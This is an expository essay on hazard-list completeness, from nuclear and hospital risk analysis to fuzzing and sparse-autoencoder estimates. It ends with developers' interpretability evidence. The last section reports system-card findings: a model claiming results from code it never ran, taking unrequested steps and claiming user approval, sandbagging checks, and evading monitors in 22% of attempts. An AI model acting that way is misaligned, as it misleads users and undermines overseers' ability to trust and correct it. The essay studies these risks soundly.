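Other methods are meant to reduce the chance that a cause goes unlisted. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. A team breaks a machine or procedure into components or steps, lists the ways each could fail, and traces the effects. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that such scores are only ranks, so their product has no clear meaning. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, and so do 8, 3 and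 8, but raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first product and 24 to the second.

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant's design section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow and pressure. For "reverse flow" in a particular pipe, the team asks what could push liquid backwards and what would happen then.

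Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, which can happen even when every component works. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process. For every control action, they ask whether a hazard could follow if the action is missing, given wrongly, mistimed, out of order, or applied for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out scenarios that would lead to each unsafe action.

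All three methods make a team ask about things it might have skipped. But each starts from a document (a list of steps, a design drawing or a control diagram), and no guide word prompts a question about something missing from that document.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), the first large attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor accident from fault trees and event trees. The study took three years and cost $3 million. According to an NRC history, the team greatly improved the method but had limited data, and the executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data justified.

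Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group's report, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound and recommended using it more widely. The group could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. Some choices, such as giving little credit to operators who improvise during an accident, biased the estimate upward, while inadequate treatment of common-cause failures may have biased it downward.

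The study included an allowance for unidentified common causes. One technique took the geometric mean of the failure probability if the parts failed independently and the probability if they always failed together. For the two pumps these are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$, and the geometric mean is about $3 \times 10^{-5}$. That is much closer to the true $10^{-4}$ than the independent figure is, but only by luck, since the calculation used no information about floods. Lewis and colleagues called the model arbitrary.

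The group wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing event trees and fault trees. It said the important thing is to be able to show with reasonable assurance that the analysts have omitted only small contributions. It counted a contribution as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. The pump tree without the flood would fail this standard by a wide margin.

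Lewis and colleagues distinguished two ways in which the study could have fallen short. First, the analysts might have discarded too many of the accident sequences they had thought of. Rough estimates of the discarded sequences can be used to check for this, and the study team had found their total to be small. Lewis's group saw no reason to doubt this, though it had not checked the figures independently. Second, the analysts might have lacked the insight to list every important sequence. This cannot be checked by calculation, because a total cannot include sequences that nobody listed.

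The group looked to experience instead. In the three years since publication, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled or tripled the estimated risk. American reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a core melt. By then, if the study had missed a major accident, its precursors (incidents in which part of an accident sequence occurs) might have begun to appear. For example, if a sequence ends in a melt once in 10,000 reactor-years and its last step goes wrong one time in 100, the earlier steps will occur together about once in 100 reactor-years.

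The group knew of one possible precursor, a fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle started the fire, which damaged the cables of many safety systems at once. It was a common-cause failure much like the flood, and operators had to improvise to keep the core covered with water.

Some members concluded that unidentified sequences would at most multiply the estimated risk by a small factor, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could make anyone highly confident about the sum of many known and unknown sequences in a system as complex as a nuclear plant. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.

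### Three Mile Island as a check

Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

Engineers would describe this as a transient (a disturbance of normal running) followed by a small loss-of-coolant accident and made worse by human error. WASH-1400 had named all three as important contributors to risk, but the NRC had not acted on this finding. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the agency's research and regulation did not reflect it.

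The accident is a weaker check on the probabilities. WASH-1400 had estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which implies about a 2.5% chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years. The accident could have been bad luck, or the estimate could have been too low. It fits the group's view that the study's uncertainty range was too narrow.

The accident also happened in a reactor of a different make from the two that WASH-1400 had analysed in detail. The study had extended its results from those two to 98 others without estimating the extra uncertainty. For example, Lewis and colleagues noted that one of the two had a device that automatically stopped certain pumps, which cut its calculated probability of a core melt after a failed emergency shutdown by a factor of ten. Many other reactors lacked one.

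The accident did make the method respectable. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) dates the nuclear industry's use of probabilistic risk assessment, which combines fault trees with failure data, to the period after Three Mile Island. NASA had earlier calculated an unacceptably low chance of success for a mission, and the result discouraged the agency from making more such calculations. It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986.

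### Two teams, two lists

Nobody can check a hazard list against a complete one, but researchers can compare it with another team's list. In one experiment, two groups of staff from two hospitals in the same English health service trust separately carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They agreed on the five main steps of the process, from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it. Each group then listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 appeared on both lists. The groups also scored the failures very differently, so they would have fixed different things first.

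Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved doses that patients never received. This was the most common problem in the reports, and neither group had listed it. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 59%, but with so few incidents the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 79%. The estimate also includes only incidents that staff noticed and reported, and a failure that is hard for a team to imagine may also be hard for staff to notice.

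In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared two methods in a London service that monitors patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Five people used a version of FMEA for six hours and listed 72 risks. Five others, from the same professions, spent two hours on a structured "what if" discussion and listed 61.

| | FMEA (72 risks) | "What if" (61 risks) |
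|---|---|---|
| Also on the other list | 16 | 17 |
| Partly on the other list | 14 | 11 |
| Not on the other list | 42 | 33 |

The counts in the first row differ because one group sometimes split what the other treated as a single risk. Of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated highest, none had a full match on the other group's list and seven had no match at all, including recording an incorrect dose. Even so, nine of the ten participants thought that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

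The gap could come from the people, the methods or the time allowed, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed. But the two groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service, which should have made their lists more alike. From the overlap between the lists, Potts and colleagues estimated, under certain assumptions, that there might be about 190 risks in all.

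Both groups worked from the same diagram, which showed only the parts of the service that the clinic controlled. As a result, both largely missed the risks that arose when patients moved between services, for example between the clinic and their family doctor, even though earlier investigations had found these to be the most serious. Comparing the two lists could not reveal this omission. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinics took blood samples.

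Two teams that work from the same description can agree and both be wrong, much as two screening tests can miss the same tumour. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods with evidence from past incidents. But *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 49 of 62 studies used a single method.

### What engineers offer instead of completeness

American nuclear regulators now treat incompleteness as a kind of uncertainty distinct from uncertainty about the numbers in a risk model or about which model to use. The NRC's current guidance, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), also divides incompleteness into known and unknown gaps.

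A plant's owner may know that the analysis leaves out earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. The owner can then extend the analysis or make a bounding argument, which means assuming the worst about the missing item and showing that the total risk would still be acceptable. For example, the owner could assume that every earthquake above a certain strength destroys the cooling system, and the risk would still be acceptable if such earthquakes were rare enough.

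Drouin and colleagues point out that bounding works only for known gaps. For unknown gaps, they rely on safety margins and a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Engineers base their case that omitted risks are small on these measures, the search for precursors and the use of independent barriers.

A safety margin can protect against causes that nobody has named. A tank built to hold twice its normal pressure will survive a pressure rise of half, whether or not the fault tree includes the cause. The margin gives no protection against causes that act in other ways, such as corrosion.

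Independent barriers can also protect against causes that nobody listed. At Three Mile Island the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material, although few people had expected the accident to unfold as it did. If the plant with two pumps has a barrier that fails one time in ten regardless of what went wrong, the barrier cuts the risk of a release from the flood to a tenth, just as it does for the listed causes. But it gives no protection if the flood also disables it, so claiming that barriers are independent means claiming that no unlisted cause can disable them together.

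Precursors help only if someone recognises them and passes on the warning. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a similar reactor, and its operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. The lesson did not reach the Three Mile Island operators in time.

Revisions made after an accident close a gap for everyone who builds later. After the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC wrote rules to keep one fire from disabling redundant safety systems. Learning this way suits only failures that a society can survive and study.

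### Hazard lists for AI

The engineers' methods have recently reached AI developers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, concludes that the established methods are of limited use for the most advanced systems. Probabilistic risk assessment assumes that analysts can broadly identify the ways a system may fail before it does. This holds reasonably well for a reactor, which has known components and operating limits. A general-purpose model works in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide the error, and reaches its outputs by a process that people cannot easily follow. The paper lists covering the whole range of risks as an unsolved problem.

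Developers' hazard lists come mostly from discussion. According to Mylius, the safety frameworks of leading AI companies mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but none described a systematic method in detail. The hospital experiments suggest that two such workshops would produce rather different lists and that participants would be satisfied with both.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tries to make the search more systematic. Assessors work through a classification of a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, what it can act on, and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect they ask what harm could come from the system's competence and from its incompetence, which is meant to correct a "common myopia" about how systems fail. They also trace paths forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from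 the harm to the system. Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust and defensible, although one of them helped to develop it. Working through a classification makes it harder to skip a known category, but it does not help with a danger outside the classification, just as the warfarin clinic's diagram did not help with risks that arose elsewhere.

Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI agent that helps with a company's research and might try to send confidential code outside the company. Other models and human reviewers check the agent's work. Mylius went through the control actions one by one and found several ways each could become unsafe. For example, the people in charge might shut the agent down too late, or a reviewer might approve harmful work. Mylius concludes that the method can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Measuring how many causes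 STPA itself misses would take separate teams working on the same system, as in the hospitals.

The analysis took its list of hazards from an existing threat model, so it would miss any hazard that the threat model left out. Mylius prints four of the threat model's 18 hazards and follows one of them. The analysis also treated the AI model as a single box in the diagram. Mylius presents STPA as a way to study the system around a model, and leaves what happens inside the model to interpretability research.

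Examining a network's internals does not supply the missing list. An FMEA of a pump starts from records of how thousands of similar pumps have failed. A neuron or attention head has no specification and no such record, so there is no agreed definition of its failure. A network can also produce a harmful answer while every part does what training shaped it to do, so a search for broken parts would find nothing. STPA suits this kind of accident better because it looks for harm from interactions between working parts, but it needs a diagram of what controls what, and nobody can draw the whole diagram for a partly understood network.

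Researchers could draw a fault tree from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, with a harmful answer as the top event and the known harmful features as causes. The tree would still need the box marked "any other cause" to cover features the dictionary left out, features with the wrong label, and computations the dictionary cannot express. Even a correct account of one mechanism may cover only one branch of the tree. The toy network that Hadad and colleagues verified had two routes to the same output, one through a single component and one through a pair, like the tank and the two pumps.

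Common causes are a particular concern when several safeguards rely on the same knowledge. If reviewers search a dictionary for dangerous features before a model's release, and a monitor watches the same features while people use the model, both will miss a danger that has no entry in the dictionary, just as repeated PSA tests can all miss a tumour that releases little PSA. A similar problem arises when a copy of an agent's own model checks its work, as one of the monitors in Mylius's example does, because the two copies may share a blind spot.

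Lewis and colleagues' standard of reasonable assurance is also harder to apply to neural networks. They could ask whether an omitted accident sequence would double the risk because WASH-1400 had estimated the total risk and hundreds of reactor-years gave a rough check on that estimate. Researchers who have examined part of a network have no such estimate.

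## Can the number of missed cases be estimated from the cases found?

Someone with an incomplete list can sometimes estimate how many items are missing from it. Ecologists often do this because they cannot catch every animal in a forest, and software engineers have borrowed two of their methods. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two independent searches to estimate how many items both missed. The Good-Turing estimator needs only one search, and estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen.

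### What the overlap between two searches reveals

Suppose two reviewers read the same program separately. One finds 50 faults and the other finds 40, with 20 on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found 20 of the first reviewer's 50 faults, or 40%. If the second reviewer finds 40% of all faults, the 40 on that list are 40% of the total, so the program has 100. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ faults on the two lists and $m$ on both, the estimate is

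$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Together the reviewers have found 70 different faults, so they have missed about 30. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch. It can estimate a miss rate without planted faults, because each list supplies known cases for testing the other. By the same formula, the two hospital groups, which each listed 50 hazards and had 17 in common, missed about 64.

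In the early 1990s, software engineers began applying capture-recapture to inspections, in which several people read a design or a piece of code before anyone runs it. In 2000 Briand and colleagues tested the main versions of the method on data from real inspections and recommended one that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low.

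### Why the estimate is usually too low

The simple formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 50 easy faults and 50 hard ones, and each reviewer finds 80% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each list has 45 faults, and 32.5 are on both. The formula gives about 62 faults in total. The reviewers have found 57 or 58, so they think they have missed about 5 when they have missed more than 40.

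The lists overlap so much because both reviewers find the easy faults, which makes each reviewer look more thorough than they are. If two equally skilled reviewers find a fault with a probability that has mean $\bar p$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across the faults, the estimate is typically close to

$$\frac{N}{1+\sigma^2/\bar p^{\,2}},$$

where $N$ is the true number. This equals $N$ only if the variance is zero, and is otherwise too low. Adding 50 faults that neither reviewer could ever find would leave both lists, and therefore the estimate, unchanged.

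The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer checks only the calculations and the other only the error messages, their lists will hardly overlap, however thorough they are. The overlap will also look too small if both describe the same fault in different words and nobody notices the match.

### The chance of seeing something new

The Good-Turing estimator dates from Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher, a story retold in The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of an online textbook. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ observations, the estimated chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

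$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If an ecologist records 1,000 insects and 12 species appear only once, the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is about 1.2%. To see why, suppose we remove one record at random and treat it as the next insect. Its species would be missing from the other 999 records only if it had appeared once, which is true of 12 of the 1,000 records.

The formula doesn't give the number of species still missing, because that 1.2% could belong to one species or be divided among thousands. The statistician Anne Chao therefore proposed in 1984 to estimate only a lower bound on that number. If $f_2$ is the number of species seen exactly twice, at least about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ species remain unseen.

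The bound can be far below the true number. Suppose 100 common species make up almost all of the insects in a forest, and 1,000 rare species each account for one insect in 100 million. An ecologist who records 10,000 insects will see each common species about 100 times and probably no rare ones. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next insect is a new species is then zero, which is close to the true chance of 1 in 100,000. But the bound on the number of missing species is also zero, even though 1,000 are missing.

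### Residual risk in fuzzing

Fuzzing is testing with masses of inputs generated by a tool called a fuzzer. A fuzzer can run for a week without finding a fault, which leaves testers unsure what they have learned. Residual risk is the chance that the next input will reveal a fault when none so far has.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and each path through the program as a species. In one example, the fuzzer AFL ran for 12 hours on a library that reads image files, generating 63.6 million inputs and finding 4,944 paths but no crashes. Of those paths, 447 had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 447 in 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. Another 70 had appeared exactly twice. From these two counts, Chao's formula gives an estimate of about 1,430 undiscovered paths, so AFL had found about 78% of the total.

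Böhme counted a crash as part of what defines a species, so the first crash is always a new species. The chance of a first crash is therefore no higher than the chance of a new species. Böhme quoted Dijkstra's remark and replied that testing can show that bugs are absent "with a certain likelihood".

For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a lower limit. If the inputs were independent, 63.6 million without a crash would put the crash rate below about 5 in 100 million with 95% confidence. The Good-Turing figure is about 150 times higher because it includes new paths that do not crash. It is therefore useful for faults that may not cause a crash, provided they lie on untried paths. An input that takes a familiar path and produces a wrong answer without crashing does not count as new.

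Böhme also limited the claim to inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same limit in terms of an attacker. The estimate covers only vulnerabilities that an attacker could find with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer.

### How far off the estimates were

Böhme's example shows that estimates can be too low. After 24 hours, AFL had taken 95 paths once and 42 twice, which gave an estimate of about 107 undiscovered paths, with about 98% of the total already found. Over the next six days, AFL found about 300 more paths.

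Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, tested seven estimators on six widely used programs, running a fuzzer on each program for a week, 30 times. They counted basic blocks, which are stretches of code that run from start to finish without branching. The table compares the average estimates after one day with the number of blocks the fuzzer had reached by the end of the week.

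| Program | Blocks reached after one day | Seven estimates of the total, after one day | Blocks reached after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362 to 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439 to 7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004 to 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782 to 3,105 | 3,056 |

For five of the six programs, the fuzzer had passed all seven estimates by the end of the week. For gif2png and jsoncpp, every estimate after one day implied that nothing was left to find. Liyanage and colleagues call these "false peaks". The estimates also differed from each other. After a week, those for ffmpeg ranged from 22,685 to 75,424 on the same data.

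The estimators did better on five small programs, where the fuzzer could run until it had reached everything it could. After an early period, all but one were on average within 15% of the true total. But in simulations based on the larger programs, the estimates gave no useful information about the total until the fuzzer had generated roughly a tenth of the inputs needed to reach everything. The estimates are therefore least reliable early in the search, when testers most need them.

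One cause of the underestimation may be that the estimators assume a fixed distribution of inputs, in which the chance of each discovery stays constant. AFL instead keeps any input that reaches new code and generates variations of it, so one discovery makes nearby discoveries more likely. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied this bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) state that it shrinks as fuzzing continues. Their paper, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, is a plan for an experiment to find out how much of the underestimation the bias explains. They intend to compare fuzzers that build on inputs reaching new code with fuzzers that don't, and to use generated programs in which they know how much code a fuzzer can reach.

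Later that year, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, described the existing estimators as unstable and often too high. As the title indicates, using a statistical distribution that fitted the data better did not improve the estimates.

The Good-Turing estimate of residual risk tends to be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, explain that it goes wrong when testers count pieces of code instead of paths, because one input can run many new pieces at once. In their example, four pieces of code have each run exactly once after 99 inputs. The 100th input takes a long branch for the first time, which raises the number of pieces run exactly once to 1,021. The formula then gives a probability of 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

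An alternative to the Good-Turing estimate is to count the inputs that ran at least one piece of code that no other input ran. In the example there are three, so the estimated chance that the next input will run new code is 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester who stopped once the estimated risk fell below a set limit would waste about a seventh as much time as with Good-Turing.

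### Dictionaries that disagree

Training a sparse autoencoder twice is something like searching the same network twice independently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 dictionary entries, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights.

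The researchers paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each entry has one vector that determines when it activates and another that it adds to the reconstruction. A pair counted as shared if both vectors matched with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Only 42% of the entries were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, with about 131,000 entries in each dictionary, 30% were shared.

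Many of the unmatched entries had clear meanings. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest entry in the other dictionary was unrelated. These autoencoders, which kept only the $k$ strongest entries, gave less consistent results than the older design, which penalizes activity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the older design and smaller dictionaries had found that over 90% of entries were shared.

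### Estimating what both dictionaries missed

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for dictionaries, so the calculation below only illustrates the method with Paulo and Belrose's figures. When two dictionaries are the same size, the estimated total is that size divided by the share of features they have in common. For Pythia this gives $32{,}768/0.42$, or about 78,000 features. The two dictionaries together contain about 52,000 different features, so both would have missed about 26,000. For Llama, the estimated total is about 437,000, and both dictionaries would have missed nearly half of it.

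Paulo and Belrose's next experiment shows that the Pythia estimate of 78,000 features is too low. They trained seven more autoencoders, making nine in all. If there were 78,000 features, all equally easy to find, and each dictionary contained 42% of them, an entry in one dictionary would be missing from all eight others with probability $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%. The actual figure was about 35%. The nine dictionaries therefore contain over 100,000 entries with no match in any other, which is more than the estimated total.

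Some of this could be because some features are harder to find than others. The entries active least often were the least likely to be shared, although some unshared entries were active often. But Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries had a smaller share of entries in common. If each dictionary were a sample from one fixed set of features, that share should grow with dictionary size. Because it shrinks, doubling the size of the dictionaries would more than double the estimated total.

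This could happen if the entries are not distinct, countable things. One dictionary may have a single entry for punctuation where another has separate entries for commas and full stops. The pairing would then treat one subject as up to three features, and the estimate would be too high. An entry that blends several features can also fail to match anything in the other dictionary. *Position* (2025), a paper urging researchers to prioritize feature consistency, links both problems to how many entries may be active at once. A limit that is too low leads to the blending that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found. If the limit is too high, the autoencoder can learn near-duplicates, and which of them it uses may vary between training runs. The cutoff of 0.7 also affects the estimate, since a looser rule would find more matches and so lower the estimate of missing features.

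The estimate may be too low because both autoencoders were trained on the same text. Training tends to leave out rare features, so they probably missed many of the same ones. Both would also miss anything that this kind of dictionary can't express. Other errors raise the estimate, and nobody knows how large any of these errors are, so it can't be used even as a lower bound.

### Is there a fixed set of features to count?

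Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not an exhaustive list of the features it uses. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) disagree in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that the activity on any input is a sum of a few atomic features from a fixed set. They prove that, if those features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any dictionary smaller than that set that describes the activity exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once. They also prove that, under certain conditions, dictionaries of increasing size recover more of these features, starting with the most common.

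Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes. When they trained dictionaries on five different collections of text, any two shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, never exceeded 15%. The result weakens the argument that dictionaries are arbitrary, though Peng and colleagues have not shown that it holds inside a model that generates text.

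If they are right, there are features to count, but the simple capture-recapture formula would still underestimate their number. Different dictionaries would tend to contain the same common features and miss the same rare ones, just as the two reviewers both found the easy faults.

Other researchers are trying to make training more consistent. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* attributes much of the instability to three features of the usual design. Entries can be active only in positive amounts, so dictionaries often contain pairs of opposites. Entries that are active together can be too similar to separate reliably. And the part of the autoencoder that decides which entries are active may be too simple for the task. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello changed the design to address these problems, partly by allowing negative amounts, and got more consistent dictionaries with smaller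 reconstruction errors.

A reproducible dictionary makes it easier for researchers to check each other's findings, but it doesn't help estimate what the dictionary left out. If two training runs always produced the same dictionary, the overlap would be 100% and capture-recapture would estimate that nothing was missing, whatever the dictionary had left out. Similarly, running the same spelling checker twice gives two identical lists, which provide no information about the mistakes it can't recognise.

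### Counting new features in conversations

Good-Turing can be applied to the entries of a single dictionary by treating each conversation as an observation. Suppose, again as an illustration, that auditors randomly sample a million conversations from real use, and that 200 of them activate an entry that no other conversation in the sample activates. By Lee and Böhme's method of counting, about 1 in 5,000 further conversations would activate an entry that the auditors had not yet seen in use.

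This would help auditors decide whether to collect more conversations, and it avoids having to match entries between dictionaries. But the estimate would apply only to conversations from the same source, and people trying to provoke a model build on whatever worked before, much as a fuzzer does. Like feature activation coverage, the estimate would miss anything the dictionary has no entry for, and any harmful use of an entry that had already been active in harmless conversations.

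## What do developers and researchers now claim from partial knowledge of a model's internals?

Developers have no reliable estimate of what an inspection of a network has missed, but they must still decide whether to release each model. With each release, Anthropic publishes a system card that describes its tests of the model and its judgement of the risks. Several of the 2026 cards use evidence from inside the model.

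### What Anthropic inspected

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes one such inspection. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which takes a model's internal activity at one token and explains it in ordinary English. Training favours explanations from which a decoder can rebuild the original activity. An investigator built on Claude used this tool to read transcripts, looking for places where the model's activity differed from what it had said or revealed something its behaviour did not.

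Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, which people reviewed, and the card lists ten of them. In one, the model leaves out a caveat that it internally treats as important. In another, it takes a consequential step that nobody requested and represents the user as having approved it. In one transcript, from a coding session where the model could not run code, it rewrote the computer opponent in a game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs. The tool's explanation at those tokens was that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

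Anthropic did not consider any of the ten patterns a sign of significant misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what the model's developers intend. This conclusion depends on which transcripts the researchers chose. They used ones that their behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Most of these came from an early snapshot of the model, and all the activity the researchers read came from that snapshot. This is like giving biopsies to patients with positive screening tests. It can show whether a flagged transcript has a worrying cause, but not how many worrying transcripts the monitoring missed. The account of the inspection also gives no detection rate for the tool.

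Claude models also did the searching and sorting, which raises the possibility of a common-cause failure. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for favouritism by asking it to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour. It was more lenient when told that another Claude model had written them, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10. This result is reassuring about favouritism, but the test would not reveal a kind of deception that neither model can recognise.

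The same card also reports a check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The researchers randomly sampled 500 transcripts from a version of the model without safeguards and 300 from Mythos 5.1, and a grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. By the rule of three, sandbagging occurs in fewer than about 0.6% of transcripts from the version without safeguards and 1% of those from Mythos 5.1, provided the grader would recognise it. The inspection of internal activity gives no such limit because its transcripts were not a random sample.

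### "None exists", "none found" and "low risk"

Some claims based on a model's internals are that something is present. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. Anthropic may have misread the activity, but the claim does not require searching the whole model.

Anthropic's claims of absence vary in strength. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February has a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which reads as a claim that none exist. The heading comes from the part of the argument about the alignment assessment, so the evidence for it is that none were found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties", which also sounds like a fact about the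 model. The September card for Mythos 5.1 is more careful, saying that monitoring "did not find any instances" of sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

The overall verdicts are estimates of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept it there in September. According to the Mythos 5.1 card, the company still thought its arguments probably supported a lower rating, but it raised the rating because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

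A low-risk verdict rests on numbered claims about what models can do, what they tend to do and how well people would notice, not on a claim that the model lacks any dangerous mechanism. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In LinuxArena, one of the tests of this claim, Mythos 5.1 evaded a monitor in 22% of attempts when it could not reason at length first. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, evaded the weaker monitor then in use in 15% of attempts. Anthropic judged that Claim 1 was not significantly weaker, because overall Mythos 5.1 was not much better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been when the company deployed it. Anthropic also acknowledged that its evidence about alignment was somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, because its staff had used Mythos 5.1 less.

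Anthropic followed the same procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the commentator thezvi. The model's stronger covert capabilities weakened some of the supporting claims, but Anthropic said that its conclusions had more support than they needed. Thezvi tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but feared that assessing each model by its differences from the last would keep old arguments in use for too long, because each change looks small. The fear is reasonable, because if every release weakens an argument by 5%, ten releases weaken it by about 40%.

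Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new models' outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. The evidence it listed included interpretability research, monitoring during training, internal transcripts and outside testing. When a model suspects a test more often, developers have a greater need for evidence that does not depend on its behaviour.

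### What a scan could promise

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that researchers could one day give a finished model something like a brain scan. The scan would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. Developers would then treat the model and scan it again, as doctors do with a patient. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027.

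Amodei was describing a test with high sensitivity, which is a more modest aim than the complete list of a model's contents that enumerative safety requires. Researchers can measure progress towards such a test with planted behaviours, but the detection rates measured so far vary greatly with the behaviour and how it was planted.

In the same month, Shah and colleagues wrote in Google DeepMind's safety plan that enumerative safety was extremely ambitious and probably unachievable with current techniques. In May 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at the company, published an essay entitled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that current tools make errors of unknown size, that failing to find deception does not show that there is none, and that the methods may not work on much more capable models. He thought that reading a model's outputs would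 also be unreliable, since a capable model could learn to produce reassuring ones. He concluded that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several.

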